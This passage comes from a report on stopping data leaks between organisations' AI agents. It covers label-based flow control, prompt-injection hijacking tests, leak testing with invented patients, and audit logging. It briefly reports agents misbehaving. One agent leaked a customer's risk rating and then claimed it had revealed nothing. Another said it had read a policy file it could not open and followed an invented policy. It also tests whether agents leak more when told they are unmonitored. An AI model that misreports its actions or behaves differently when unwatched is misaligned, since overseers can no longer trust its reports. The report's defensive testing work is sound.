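| FIDES with checks, GPT-4o | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| FIDES with checks, o1 | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

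Under the policy, the ordinary agent completed less than half as many tasks as it did without it in every area except travel, where the policy let many tools run on untrusted data. FIDES recovered part of the loss. It did better with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, than with GPT-4o, partly because GPT-4o often confused variable names. Both models date from 2024, so current models would probably complete more tasks.

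Some of the remaining failures were unavoidable under the rules. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which an integrity check is meant to prevent.

The zero is good evidence that the checks prevent hijacking, but weaker evidence that they would keep the failure report from the insurer. In these tests, FIDES hid data in variables only when the data was untrusted, never because it was confidential. The tests also left out constrained decoding, so they provide little evidence about yes-or-no releases.

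The rule for email and messaging tools was also looser than the one in the claim dispute. The agent could message someone outside the reader set if it had read nothing untrusted. The reasoning is that no outsider could have prompted the release, so the user probably intended it. Microsoft uses the same logic in a sample policy for posting to a group chat. This is a poor default in a shared workflow, because the hospital would normally mark its own records as trusted, and the policy would then let the model send them to the wrong person by mistake. The partners should require every message to pass the reader check, whether or not the context is trusted.

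### Later systems and products

In May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) sets out several limits. Developers have to label each data source themselves, and the software treats a tool without labels as trusted and public. For a shared workflow, the opposite default would be safer. The release also ranks confidentiality in three levels: public, private and user identity. These levels can't distinguish a file for the insurer from one for the laboratory, since both would be private.

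A month later, Microsoft described prototypes that do support reader sets. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, also gained experimental support for information-flow control, though only for some tools. Microsoft published a gateway that adds labels when servers don't supply them. Someone still has to define the structure of each tool's results, write a function that labels them, and choose or write a policy, so connecting dozens of tools would take a lot of work.

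Labels also have to last as long as the data. Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, point out that labels held only while a program runs disappear when the session ends. If the agent has saved a summary to memory, the summary comes back in the next session with no label.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) addresses this by storing each result with its label. It also writes a complete plan before running any tool, follows the labels through the plan, and rejects the plan if any step would break a rule. When a later request needs a stored result, the planning model receives only a description of it. With the label checks on, planted instructions never succeeded on AgentDojo, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 53.0 to 29.0 per cent. On a version of the benchmark in which tasks build on earlier ones, attacks succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time and completion fell from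 62.5 to 35.3 per cent.

Most of that loss came from integrity checks, which rejected plans that used outside data for actions requiring trusted input. The figures therefore don't measure the loss that reader-set checks alone would cause. Stored labels would not have prevented the insurer from raising the patient's premium unless the test order's label had named only the claims staff.

Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint, which reconstructs data flows from an agent's logs after the agent has finished. They compared it with FIDES on 400 scenarios, using a score that combines the share of reported flows that were real with the share of real flows that were reported. NeuroTaint scored 0.928 and FIDES 0.522, where 1 is perfect. The comparison favours NeuroTaint because the researchers designed the scenarios around the kinds of flow it tracks. NeuroTaint can't recall a message that has already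 been sent, so it can be used for auditing but can't replace a check before sending.

### Label creep

An agent's label can only get stricter as the agent reads more. With this "label creep", an agent may be unable after a long task to write to anyone outside its organisation, even about matters unrelated to a restricted file it read. Microsoft acknowledges the problem in Agent Framework, where one untrusted item makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes that item.

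Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured how far the arrangement of agents affects the problem. They simulated thousands of tasks, each a set of linked tool calls divided among several agents, without using a language model. Some calls introduced a sensitive label, which then spread to every agent that received the data. Their measure of lost usefulness was

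*L* = sensitive tool calls / all tool calls

where a call counts as sensitive if it introduces a sensitive label or runs under one. This is a rough measure, because a policy engine wouldn't necessarily block every such call.

Creep was worse when data had to pass through intermediaries. With five working agents and four sensitive calls out of twenty, sending everything through one central coordinator raised *L* by about five percentage points compared with direct links. The coordinator's label grew with each message it relayed, and it passed that label on. A hospital that uses one coordinating agent for all its departments could expect the same effect.

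Adding more agents reduced creep because each one had a separate context. But directly linking every pair of *n* agents takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, which is 10 for five agents and 190 for twenty, and the organisation has to monitor them all. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also reduced creep in every arrangement that Gregory and colleagues tested, but creep still remained when every agent that needed to communicate had a direct link.

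Another approach is to work out which inputs actually affected an output and drop the labels of the rest. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, slightly alter the model's numerical representation of one passage and measure how far the probabilities of the next word shift. Near a given prompt, they treat the model as a noisy channel:

*Y* = *AU* + *N*

Here *U* is the small change to the passage, *A* describes how strongly it moves the output, *N* is random noise and *Y* is the result. The information that gets through is

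*I*(*U*; *Y*) = ½ log det(*I* + *τAA*ᵀ)

where the *I* on the right is the identity matrix and *τ* sets the size of the change. A passage with almost no effect on the output scores close to zero. A small language model can then examine the high-scoring passages and decide whether the flow breaks a rule.

Štorek and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that, under certain assumptions, the score doesn't understate the flow for small changes to the secret. But the differences between real secrets aren't always small. The hospital needs to know whether the output would have been different if the heart result had been negative instead of positive, and a low score for a slightly altered result doesn't settle that.

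*Sightline* (2026) reports the trade-off more directly. On AgentDojo, with a small open model as the agent, its method removed half of the unnecessary labels but missed a flow in 3.9 per cent of episodes. A missed flow can leave restricted data without its label, so this rate could be acceptable for internal meeting notes but is high for medical records.

Costa and colleagues mention a safer variant by Siddiqui and colleagues. Software identifies the inputs that seem to have influenced a response, then has the model write the response again with only those inputs in its context. The second response can carry a less restrictive label because the model didn't have the other inputs when it wrote it. If the software picks the wrong inputs, the likely result is a poor answer rather than a leak. This method requires an extra model call.

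### Declassification in practice

None of these methods would let the hospital answer the insurer's question, because the answer actually comes from the restricted report. Someone has to authorise the answer's release, and the approval should cover as little as possible.

*Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents under fixed permissions, ties each approval to one agent, one destination, the exact content, the versions of the source files and the policy in force. Each approval can be used only once. If the hospital and the laboratory approved the answer "no" for the insurer's claims agent, the hospital's agent couldn't reuse that approval to add an explanation or to write to the pricing team. If the laboratory revised its failure report, it would need to approve the answer again.

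A model can help with release decisions but shouldn't make them alone. In *SafeFlow* (2026), a system for multi-agent workflows, a model may point to the passages that bear on a release, but its explanation can't authorise one. *Agent libOS* uses a model's judgement only to veto an action or refer it to someone else. Under either rule, a model that wrongly classifies a message as harmless can't release it.

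Microsoft recommends showing the person who approves a release which data the agent wants to share and who would gain access to it. A billing manager can answer "Send the answer 'no' from the failure report to the insurer?" but not a bare request to allow the email tool. Releases that recur in every claim are better written into the policy engine as fixed exceptions.

### Simpler controls

An organisation doesn't need full label tracking to prevent many leaks. Five simpler controls can work alone or alongside it:

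| Control | What it stops | What can get past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate context for each counterparty | One partner's data appearing in work for another | The organisation's own secrets | Repeated work and more agents to monitor |
| Placeholders filled in outside the model | The model copying a hidden value | Clues in the surrounding text | The model can't reason about the value |
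| Fixed message formats | Stray details in free text | Sensitive facts in permitted fields | Agreeing and maintaining each form |
| Narrower permissions at each delegation | One agent borrowing another's access | Misuse of files that the task needs | Stalled tasks when permissions are too narrow |
| Outbound filters | Recognisable restricted text | Facts that the recipient can infer | An extra check on each message, and false alarms |

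The hospital could keep contexts separate by running one agent for the insurer and another for the laboratory. The first would never read the failure report and the second would never read the payment record, so each could write freely to its own counterparty. The agents would still need to exchange a few facts, such as whether the first run had produced a usable result, and should do so on a fixed form. A shared memory would undo the separation. Separating the agents doesn't protect the hospital's own secrets, such as the lowest fee it would accept.

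With placeholders, the agent might write "Please pay [AMOUNT_1] for the test of [PATIENT_1]", and software would fill in the values just before sending. The company that hosts the model then never receives the patient's name. The software must check the recipient when it fills in the values, or it could put the name into a message to the document-formatting company. FIDES does this by labelling each variable. In Agent Framework, however, the automatic setting hides only untrusted content, so a trusted medical record stays in the main model's context. Microsoft notes that hiding content requires a second model call and leaves the agent working from summaries.

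Reid and colleagues recommend that the shared message system enforce fixed formats, so that an agent can't switch to free text when a form doesn't fit. They also suggest verifiable claims, which let an agent prove a statement without revealing the details behind it. Their example is certifying that an account has sufficient funds without disclosing the balance. The laboratory could similarly certify that the first run had produced no usable result. Fixed formats don't prevent a leak when a permitted field is revealing, as "variant confirmation" was.

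Narrowing permissions prevents the two-step leak in which a billing clerk obtained psychiatric notes through a records agent. The records agent should act only with the permissions that everyone in the chain has:

clerk ∩ billing agent ∩ records agent

The clerk can't open the notes, so the records agent can't open them on the clerk's behalf. Each agent would pass on a temporary permission that is never wider than its own, such as permission to read one test order for fifteen minutes. Reid and colleagues favour small permission sets because they limit the damage a compromised agent can do. Narrowing the agents' permissions doesn't help if the clerk's own permissions are too broad.

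An outbound filter examines each message just before it leaves. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) introduces one for personal assistants, called FlowSeal. It intercepts every tool call that writes or shares data, whether or not the agent's model considers the call sensitive. Records carry labels based on where they came from. When needed, a separate model that doesn't receive the agent's conversation compares the outgoing text with the protected records.

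In Shim and colleagues' tests of FlowSeal, between 0 and 3.3 per cent of protected items leaked. FlowSeal scored 72.4 per cent for usefulness on harmless tasks, compared with 75.9 per cent for the best alternative. The researchers assumed that the tools were trustworthy and left planted instructions for other defences to handle. FlowSeal also relies on a model to compare the texts, so its results are less certain than those of a reader-set check.

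Štorek and colleagues criticise checks on individual outputs more generally, because such checks can let through information that the model then uses in later steps. For the disputed claim, separate contexts and fixed forms would be a sensible start, because the partners know in advance which facts they need to exchange. Label tracking becomes more useful when an agent has to work with free text from several partners at once.

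### When the recipient ignores the labels

The hospital's policy engine has no control over the insurer's systems. In Microsoft's prototypes, labels travel with the data in a metadata field of the Model Context Protocol. Software that recognises the field can keep enforcing the labels. Other software ignores the field, so older programs keep working, but the text is unprotected once it enters their agents' contexts. The data is also unprotected if the insurer's software can read the labels but the insurer has turned enforcement off.

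The hospital therefore has to settle this before it sends anything. It should count as a recipient everyone who could obtain the data if the label disappeared. Suppose the hospital wants to send a file that only the insurer's claims staff may read. If the insurer enforces labels, *R* is {claims staff} and the hospital can send the file. If it doesn't, *R* also includes the pricing team and anyone else with access to the insurer's systems, so the policy engine should block the file.

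To apply this rule, the hospital needs a list of the recipients it trusts to enforce labels. *Agent libOS* keeps such a list under the host system's control, so an agent can't add a recipient to it.

The partners can also agree to pass labels on. Reid and colleagues suggest tracing data across handoffs by tagging each item with its origin and keeping the tag at every stage. If a detail from the failure report later turned up in the wrong place, the tag would help the partners trace its source. But once a system drops the tag, the partners can't use it to follow the data any further. If the insurer can't show that its software keeps labels, the hospital can still send the approved "no" and keep the report on its own systems.

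## Testing a workflow for leaks before it is connected

A label can be wrong, a consent record can be out of date, and a policy engine can have an unnoticed gap. If the partners discover such a fault only after it leaks a real patient's data, they may be unable to get the data back. They should therefore run the whole workflow on invented patients first, using test copies of each organisation's systems.

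### Planting the data

Suppose the hospital invents a patient and gives her a full record, with a test order, psychiatric notes, a heart panel result, an address and payment details. The agents need only a few of these fields to settle her claim. The hospital includes the others to check whether restricted data turns up where it shouldn't.

El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) built 1,000 test scenarios on this principle in *AgentLeak*. A typical scenario had 29 sensitive fields, and the task needed only three of them. Two specialists, such as hospital compliance officers, rated every field, and a field went on the permitted list only if both thought the task probably required it.

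The partners in the claim dispute can take their list from the data-flow map, but they should have someone else check it. In *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), three office workers judged which items were appropriate to share in simulated tasks, and any two of them agreed on only 81 to 88.5 per cent of the items.

The planted items should take several forms, because each needs a different kind of check:

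| Planted item | Where it sits | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| A nonsense word, "quillmarsh" | Psychiatric notes | Exact search |
| A realistic patient number | Another patient's line in the sample log | Search for the number's format |
| "The panel found a variant linked to disease" | Heart panel result | A person or model that can recognise a paraphrase |

El Yagoubi and colleagues used all three forms. Exact search found 8 per cent of the leaks they classified, and format searches found another 10 per cent. The other 82 per cent were mostly reworded facts, such as a remark that a patient "is being treated for diabetes" instead of a diagnosis code. A test that searches only for exact strings would miss nearly all of these reworded leaks.

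The data also has to look real. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes earlier tests in which agents saw addresses such as bob@example.com and tended to assume that the whole situation was artificial. An agent that assumes this may behave differently with real patients. Reid and colleagues suggest a check for collusion that would also work for leaks. Testers tell the agent in some runs that it is being evaluated and in others that nobody is monitoring it, and change nothing else. If the agent leaks more when told it is unmonitored, a test run without leaks is only weak evidence that it won't leak in real use.

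### Recording every channel and counting leaks

El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish seven channels through which data can leak: final outputs, messages between agents, requests to tools, results from tools, shared memory, logs and saved files. The hospital can record all seven for its own agent but not for the insurer's, so each partner has to record its own agent's channels and share the test records.

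The partners should count a run as a leak if any planted field reaches a person or organisation outside its reader set, in any wording and through any channel. If an agent copies a field needlessly but only permitted readers can see it, the partners should count that separately, as exposure.

Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, turned their counting rules into narrow factual questions. A checker can easily establish whether an email contained a password, but people can disagree about whether it contained "sensitive information".

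The checker should look at what the agent sent and ignore the agent's own account of it. In one of Baek and colleagues' runs, an agent handling a refund noted that it must not reveal the customer's internal risk rating. It then sent the customer a message containing the rating and reported that it had revealed nothing.

A test doesn't show whether an agent would leak data to the insurer if the agent never writes to the insurer during the test. Baek and colleagues mark a safety question "not applicable" when the agent didn't reach the relevant step. They leave these questions out of the safety score and report how often they occurred, which can matter more than the score itself. In an earlier round of the same exercise, one small model scored 59.6 per cent for safety in South Korea's runs, but 82 per cent of its criteria were marked not applicable.

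### Leaks that never reach the final answer

El Yagoubi and colleagues ran their scenarios on five models, with one agent coordinating the work and another carrying it out. After they removed failed runs, 4,979 traces, or records of complete runs, remained. At least one forbidden field appeared in the final output in 27.2 per cent of traces, in messages between agents in 68.8 per cent, and in shared memory in 46.7 per cent. In 68.9 per cent of traces, there was a leak in at least one of these three channels.

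The models differed widely, but all of them leaked more in messages than in outputs:

| Model | Leak in final output (%) | Leak in messages between agents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3 | 28.1 |
| GPT-4o | 17.2 | 76.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.2 | 75.3 |
| Mistral Large | 47.5 | 96.2 |

El Yagoubi and colleagues conclude that an audit of final outputs alone misses 41.7 per cent of violations. That figure is actually a difference in percentage points:

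68.9 − 27.2 = 41.7

In 41.7 per cent of all traces, the output was clean but there was a leak somewhere else. Since 68.9 per cent of all traces leaked, an output-only audit would miss about 60 per cent of the leaking traces (41.7 / 68.9).

These rates need careful interpretation because the five models date from 2024 and the benchmark counts needless sharing between two agents in the same system as a leak. Much of this sharing would be exposure if both agents belonged to the hospital, but the same message would carry the data across an organisational boundary if one belonged to the insurer.

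The rates also vary within the study, and the researchers don't adequately explain why. In the main data, messages between agents leaked in 69.3 per cent of runs without an attacker. In smaller tests of four agent frameworks, also without an attacker, the rate was between 28 and 35 per cent. The researchers attribute the gap to attacks, but attacks made almost no difference in the main data. In another set of runs, used to compare defences, outputs leaked more than internal channels did. The study is good evidence that auditors need to read the messages between agents, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how often those messages leak.

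The comparison of defences also shows that filtering the final answer is not enough. One filter cut the leak rate in final outputs from 48 to 1 per cent, but the rate in internal channels stayed at 31 per cent. In a further sample of 100 scenarios per model, agents passed sensitive data to outside tools in 62 to 86 per cent of cases. A test of the claim dispute should therefore include the document-formatting service, even though the contract forbids using it.

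### Following classification and sharing rules

Baek and colleagues published the results of a joint test by the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes in June 2026. It had no attackers. Three unnamed models worked through 12 routine office, customer-service and personal tasks, and the researchers looked for five kinds of failure:

- *Data awareness*: mishandling data that is sensitive anywhere, such as a password.
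- *Audience awareness*: sending data to the wrong recipient.
- *Policy compliance*: breaking written rules, including document classifications and sharing policies.
- *Data minimisation*: retrieving or passing on more than the task needs.
- *Access-boundary awareness*: opening systems or records outside the task.

Each institute built its own test system and ran every task ten times with each model. This table shows the percentage of runs that met every safety criterion:

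| Model | Singapore's tasks, run by Singapore | Singapore's tasks, run by Korea | Korea's tasks, run by Singapore | Korea's tasks, run by Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51.7 | 56.7 | 46.4 | 40.0 |
| B | 100 | 98.3 | 60.0 | 52.9 |
| C | 55.0 | 47.5 | 36.5 | 38.0 |

Only 15.0 to 58.3 per cent of runs were both fully safe and fully correct. Most failures were partial, since models met at least 80 per cent of the individual safety criteria in every setting, but breaking even one rule can send a test result to an insurer.

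The study gives no separate score for classification and sharing rules, so the evidence on them comes from individual tasks. In one, an agent had to follow a company's data-sharing policy while welcoming new employees. Model B did this without error in all ten runs at both institutes. In another, a customer asking about a late delivery pressed the agent for supplier details that company rules kept private. In Singapore's runs, models A and C completed the delivery task perfectly every time, but none of their runs was fully safe.

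Agents also did badly when they had to move material from a restricted place to a public one. One of Korea's tasks was to copy software settings from a private repository into a public template, leaving out the passwords and server addresses. In Korea's own runs, the models met 81.4 to 100 per cent of the correctness criteria, but at most one run in ten was fully safe. The hospital's agent has a similar job when it turns an internal file into an appeal that the insurer will read.

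The task closest to a shared workflow involved two outside partners with different permissions. One could see a customer's contract plan and payment status but not her name or address, and the other had the reverse permissions. The partners in the claim dispute could copy this design by giving the insurer and the laboratory opposite permissions and checking each message separately.

A test should also include a case where the data-sharing policy is missing. In the earlier round of the exercise, which the Singapore AI Safety Institute published in January 2026, one agent could not open the file containing the policy. It claimed to have read the file, invented a policy and followed that, when the safe response would have been to stop and ask.

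### Asking for a thorough answer

Fu and colleagues simulated 125 workplace tasks in which an agent searched a user's emails, chats and documents and then wrote to a superior, a subordinate, a colleague, another part of the organisation or an outsider. The search normally returned four items the recipient needed and four the recipient should not see. Across nine models, the agent disclosed at least one forbidden item in 15.8 to 50.9 per cent of runs.

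Messages to outsiders generally leaked less than messages within the company. GPT-5 broke the rules in 16.7 per cent of external tasks and 41.7 per cent of tasks between colleagues, although each figure is based on about 25 tasks. External leaks could still be serious. LeadDev's *Frontier AI models haemorrhage sensitive data* (2026) describes an agent that, while negotiating a software renewal, told the supplier about its own side's tactics, its reserve budget and a planned acquisition.

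Ordinary instructions made GPT-5 leak more. Asking it to be thorough and concrete raised the violation rate substantially, and naming particular sources to use nearly doubled the rate. The agent also conveyed less of the information the recipient needed.

The second result is less surprising than it sounds because, in the published example, the user tells the agent to mention to an employee that management has discussed putting him on a performance plan. The test therefore partly measures whether the agent obeys a bad instruction. The request for thoroughness is a fairer test and more likely to occur in practice. An insurer's agent could easily ask for "a complete explanation of the repeat test", so the partners should include requests like this in their tests.

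The test records should also be of realistic size. When Fu and colleagues raised the number of items of each kind from one to 12, more runs contained a violation. Testing with an invented patient who has a two-page file would make the workflow look safer than it is.

### Leaks from combined answers

All the tests so far look for a planted fact in something an agent sent. They would miss the case in which the insurer's agent works out the heart panel result from the billing list and the hospital's ordering rules. Lahjouji and Colaco think checks on individual steps are less effective against this kind of leak than against any other.

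Testing each agent separately doesn't solve the problem either. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) analyses a chain in which each agent *i* has its own secret *Sᵢ* and produces an output *Oᵢ*. Suppose that every agent meets a limit on how much its output reveals about its secret:

*I*(*Oᵢ*; *Sᵢ*) ≤ *εᵢ*

The whole chain can still reveal much more than these limits suggest, because later agents reuse and transform what earlier ones produced.

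Patil and colleagues tested agents together. Among agents that only reasoned step by step, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro had low refusal rates, while GPT-5 refused 70.5 per cent of sensitive questions. When GPT-5 also had a list of risky combinations and a history of earlier questions, it refused 92.1 per cent and answered about as many harmless requests as before. This is promising for a shared workflow because each agent can use its own history without pooling records with other organisations, but the same additions did not improve Qwen3-32B's results.

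They also paired each sensitive question with a harmless one that needed a similar combination of answers. The best defence blocked the sensitive question and allowed the harmless one in only 61.8 per cent of pairs.

For the claim dispute, the partners could create pairs of invented patients whose records differ only in the heart panel result and its consequences, such as the extra test on the bill. They would run one randomly chosen claim from each pair, then give everything the insurer received to a separate model and ask it to guess the result. Over 20 pairs, random guessing would produce 15 or more correct answers only about 2 per cent of the time. A score that high would suggest a leak, even if no message mentioned the result. The entry "variant confirmation" would probably cause such a leak.

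### Applying the results to newer models

El Yagoubi and colleagues tested models from 2024. The newest model tested by Fu and colleagues and by Patil and colleagues was GPT-5, from 2025. The meeting-summary test by Mireshghallah and colleagues is older still and is now mainly of historical interest.

The partners need results for the exact models, instructions and tools they plan to use. The models of late 2026 may be more capable without leaking less. GPT-5 was better than the other two models at refusing risky combinations when it had only step-by-step reasoning to rely on. But when Fu and colleagues compared three sizes of GPT-4.1, the larger versions leaked more. The researchers suggest that smaller models sometimes avoided leaks only because they overlooked the sensitive details. More reasoning effort reduced GPT-5's leaks only slightly.

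### Unreliable automated judges

Reading hundreds of full traces by hand is slow, so all these researchers used a language model as a judge. Such judges sometimes miss violations and sometimes report ones that did not happen. In the January round of the joint exercise, human reviewers disagreed with the judge on 18 per cent of safety criteria. A common error was to treat an agent's access to sensitive data as a violation even when the agent had disclosed nothing.

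In the June results, people and the judge agreed on 99.3 per cent of the criteria they reviewed in Singapore's runs and 95.6 per cent in Korea's. Narrow factual questions probably improved agreement, though the tasks and models had also changed. One remaining error favoured the agent, which had read only the titles of some files and so never saw the secrets inside. The judge called this an "effective protective measure", but the human reviewer marked the question not applicable.

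Before a launch, missing a leak is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. Fu and colleagues compared their judge with the majority view of three people. In 38 of the 43 disagreements, the judge had missed a disclosure.

The partners should use exact searches wherever possible and leave only paraphrases to the judge. They should also have people read a sample of the traces, including ones the judge passed, and plant some known leaks to measure how many the judge catches.

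### Counting completed tasks as well as leaks

An agent that refuses every request would pass a test that counts only leaks. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest violation rate, 15.8 per cent, but conveyed only 53.1 per cent of the information that recipients needed. GPT-5 conveyed 93.0 per cent, with a violation rate of 27.8 per cent. Instructing GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information lowered its violation rate to 21.3 per cent, but also reduced the share of needed information it conveyed to 81.0 per cent.

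Software outside the model can prevent more leaks. El Yagoubi and colleagues built a filter that removed forbidden fields from messages between agents and from shared memory. In 120 scenarios, it reduced leaks in these channels from 31.5 to 2.4 per cent, while task completion fell from 78.6 to 73.9 per cent. But when they stopped agents from sharing any sensitive data, only 35 to 65 per cent of tasks succeeded. FIDES's checks also stopped some legitimate tasks, so the partners should decide in advance how many stalled claims they can accept.

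### A counterparty's agent that nobody can inspect

The hospital can't examine the insurer's model, instructions or memory, and no single organisation can test the whole system. Reid and colleagues call this the joint evaluation gap. Their preferred remedy is a shared test environment that closely resembles the real one, with an agreement that obliges every partner to take part and share the results. They also recommend including an agent the testers have deliberately compromised, since tests of single agents can't show how an attack spreads. Methods for hosting agents from several organisations in one test are still under development.

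If the insurer won't take part, the hospital can build substitutes for the insurer's agent. Reid and colleagues suggest testing against a range of plausible counterparties, which could include copies of the hospital's own agent. The range should include an agent that asks only for what it needs, one that keeps asking for more, one that ignores labels and one that passes on planted instructions. The test conversations should last as long as real disputes, because some leaks may appear only after many messages. These tests are weaker than joint ones because they depend on the hospital's guesses about how the insurer built its agent.

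Tests run before the workflow is connected can still show a good deal about the hospital's side. Every message to the insurer leaves through the hospital's own systems, so staff can record and check it there without knowing anything about the recipient.

It is harder to test what the insurer does with the data afterwards, but the hospital can detect some uses from outside. With the insurer's permission, it could invent many pairs of otherwise identical patients, submit a claim for only one patient in each pair, and request premium quotes for both. If the quotes consistently differed, the pricing agent would probably be using claim data. Equal quotes would not prove that the insurer had deleted the data.

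### How many clean runs are enough

The partners should set the pass criterion before they start testing. For the disputed claim, a reasonable criterion is that no restricted field reaches an unauthorised reader in 299 completed runs, and that the agents complete at least 90 per cent of the claims they attempt. The 90 per cent threshold is a business decision, and the number of runs comes from a calculation.

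Suppose that the partners want 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of runs leak. If the true leak rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The partners need enough runs that a workflow with a leak rate of 1 per cent would pass by luck no more than 5 per cent of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

Rounding up gives 299. Other limits need very different numbers:

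| Leak rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Each institute in the joint exercise ran each task ten times per model. Ten runs without a leak rule out only leak rates above about 26 per cent. Model B's perfect record on the employee task is therefore encouraging, but far from enough to justify connecting a hospital to an insurer.

The partners need more clean runs if the judge misses some leaks. The judge that El Yagoubi and colleagues used missed 7.4 per cent of leaks in a validation test. With the same miss rate, a judge would detect leaks in only 0.926 per cent of runs of a workflow that leaks in 1 per cent, and the partners would need 323 clean runs. If one run in ten stalls before finishing, they would need to start about 359.

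If a run leaks, the workflow fails. The partners have to fix the cause and start again from zero, rather than continue until they have 299 clean runs. They could instead agree beforehand to allow one leak, but they would then need 473 runs for the same confidence.

The right limit depends on the data and the number of claims. At a leak rate of 1 per cent, an insurer with 1,000 disputed claims a month could expect about ten leaks a month. The partners might tolerate that for an internal reference number but not for a genetic test result, where they might prefer the 0.1 per cent limit and 2,995 runs.

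The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble the real work. Repeating one invented claim 299 times would show only how the agents handle that claim, so the patients, disputes and wording should vary as they do in practice. The calculation doesn't cover attackers, who would look for the rare case that fails. If a supplier updates a model or a partner changes its agent's instructions or tools, the earlier runs tested a different workflow, so the partners have to test again.

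## Recording governance events across organisations

A workflow can pass 299 test runs and still leak data in ordinary use. Someone then has to work out which agent sent what, which rule allowed it and where the data went next. In the disputed claim, the evidence would be in three sets of logs, one at each organisation. Reid and colleagues use the term *broken attribution chain* for cases where nobody can join such records across organisations.

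A governance event is a recorded moment when a person or program applied, overrode or broke a data rule. Ordinary technical logs record every model call and tool call, mainly so engineers can find faults. An investigator looking for one improper disclosure needs a much shorter record that shows the rules as well as the actions.

### Which moments to record

Eight kinds of event deserve a record:

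| Event | Example from the claim dispute | What it helps to establish later |
|---|---|---|
| Label assigned or changed | The insurer's software marks an Internal hospital file as Protected | Whether the file had the right label when it moved |
| Consent check | The hospital's software finds the patient's consent active | Whether permission existed at that moment |
| Boundary crossing | The hospital's agent sends the insurer the outcome of the quality check | Who received the data, and when |
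| Blocked action | The policy engine stops a message that draws on the failure report | What the controls prevented or delayed |
| Override | A billing manager sends a blocked message anyway | Who accepted the risk |
| Declassification | The hospital and the laboratory release the answer "no" | Who authorised the wider readership |
| First-time access | The insurer's pricing agent opens a test order for the first time | When a new use of the data began |
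| Confirmed breach | The hospital establishes that the insurer holds the heart panel result | When the legal deadlines started |

The partners should record crossings even when every rule permits them. The insurer's agent worked out the test result from two permitted answers, and a log of only blocked messages would contain neither answer.

An override lets one action go ahead but, unlike a declassification, leaves the label unchanged. If managers keep overriding the same rule for the same reason, the rule is probably wrong and the partners should change it.

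### An event format, filled in

This is the hospital's record of one planned handoff, in which its agent tells the insurer's agent that the first blood sample failed its quality check:

| Field | Entry | Where the entry comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Event number and type | H-9154, boundary crossing | Hospital's message system |
| Workflow | W-58C1 | Number shared by all three partners |
| Time | 14 September 2026, 09:42:07 UTC | Message system's clock |
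| Agent role and instance | Claims correspondence agent, run 8813 | Software that runs the agent |
| Principal | Hospital billing office | Sign-in system |
| Organisation | Hospital | Signing key |
| Data reference | D-7730, version 1 | Hospital's record store |
| Original label | Laboratory: Claim | Label on arrival |
| Local label | Hospital: Internal, Claim | Label converter |
| Purpose | Resolve the duplicate charge on this claim | Case system that opened the task |
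| Permission relied on | Consent record K-118, version 2, active at 09:42:06; data agreement | Consent system and contract list |
| Rule applied | Data-flow map, row 4; policy version 7 | Policy engine |
| Decision | Allowed | Policy engine |
| Recipient | Insurer's claims agent, acting for the insurer | Message system |
| Preceding event | L-2207, the laboratory's handoff to the hospital | Number carried with the data |

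An investigator can see from the record that the outcome of a quality check went to the insurer, but the word "failed" doesn't appear there. Anyone who needs the outcome itself has to look up D-7730 under its own access rules.

The agent's role describes its job, and the instance identifies a single run with a particular model and set of instructions. The hospital needs both because a supplier may replace the model without renaming the role. The permission field records the result of the check at 09:42:06. If the patient withdraws her consent at 10:05, the record will still show that the transfer had permission when it happened.

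The insurer writes its own record when the message arrives, with Protected as the local label and H-9154 as the preceding event. The preceding-event field should accept several numbers, since an agent often builds one answer from two or three earlier messages.

An explicit link between events is safer than relying on their times. The three organisations' clocks may disagree by a few seconds, and two events that follow each other closely may be unrelated. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, likewise uses a scheme in which the order of two steps never counts as evidence that one depended on the other.

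### What existing standards supply

The partners don't have to invent everything, but none of the obvious standards covers all of these fields.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording how software runs, describes a task as a trace made up of timed steps called spans. In April 2026, its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* had fields for the agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation, the model and the data source, but none for a label, a purpose or a permission.

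These conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* redirects readers to a separate repository for them. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post on the website of the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, dates the move to June and reports that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August. Wang advises companies to keep to one version of the fields and to add their own fields beside the standard ones. A hospital could add labels and permissions this way.

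OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* also lists conventions for the Model Context Protocol, the standard that Asana's connector used. According to the TrueFoundry post, these conventions pass a trace identifier from one side of a connection to the other. Two organisations could use the identifier to match their records if the software on both sides supports it.

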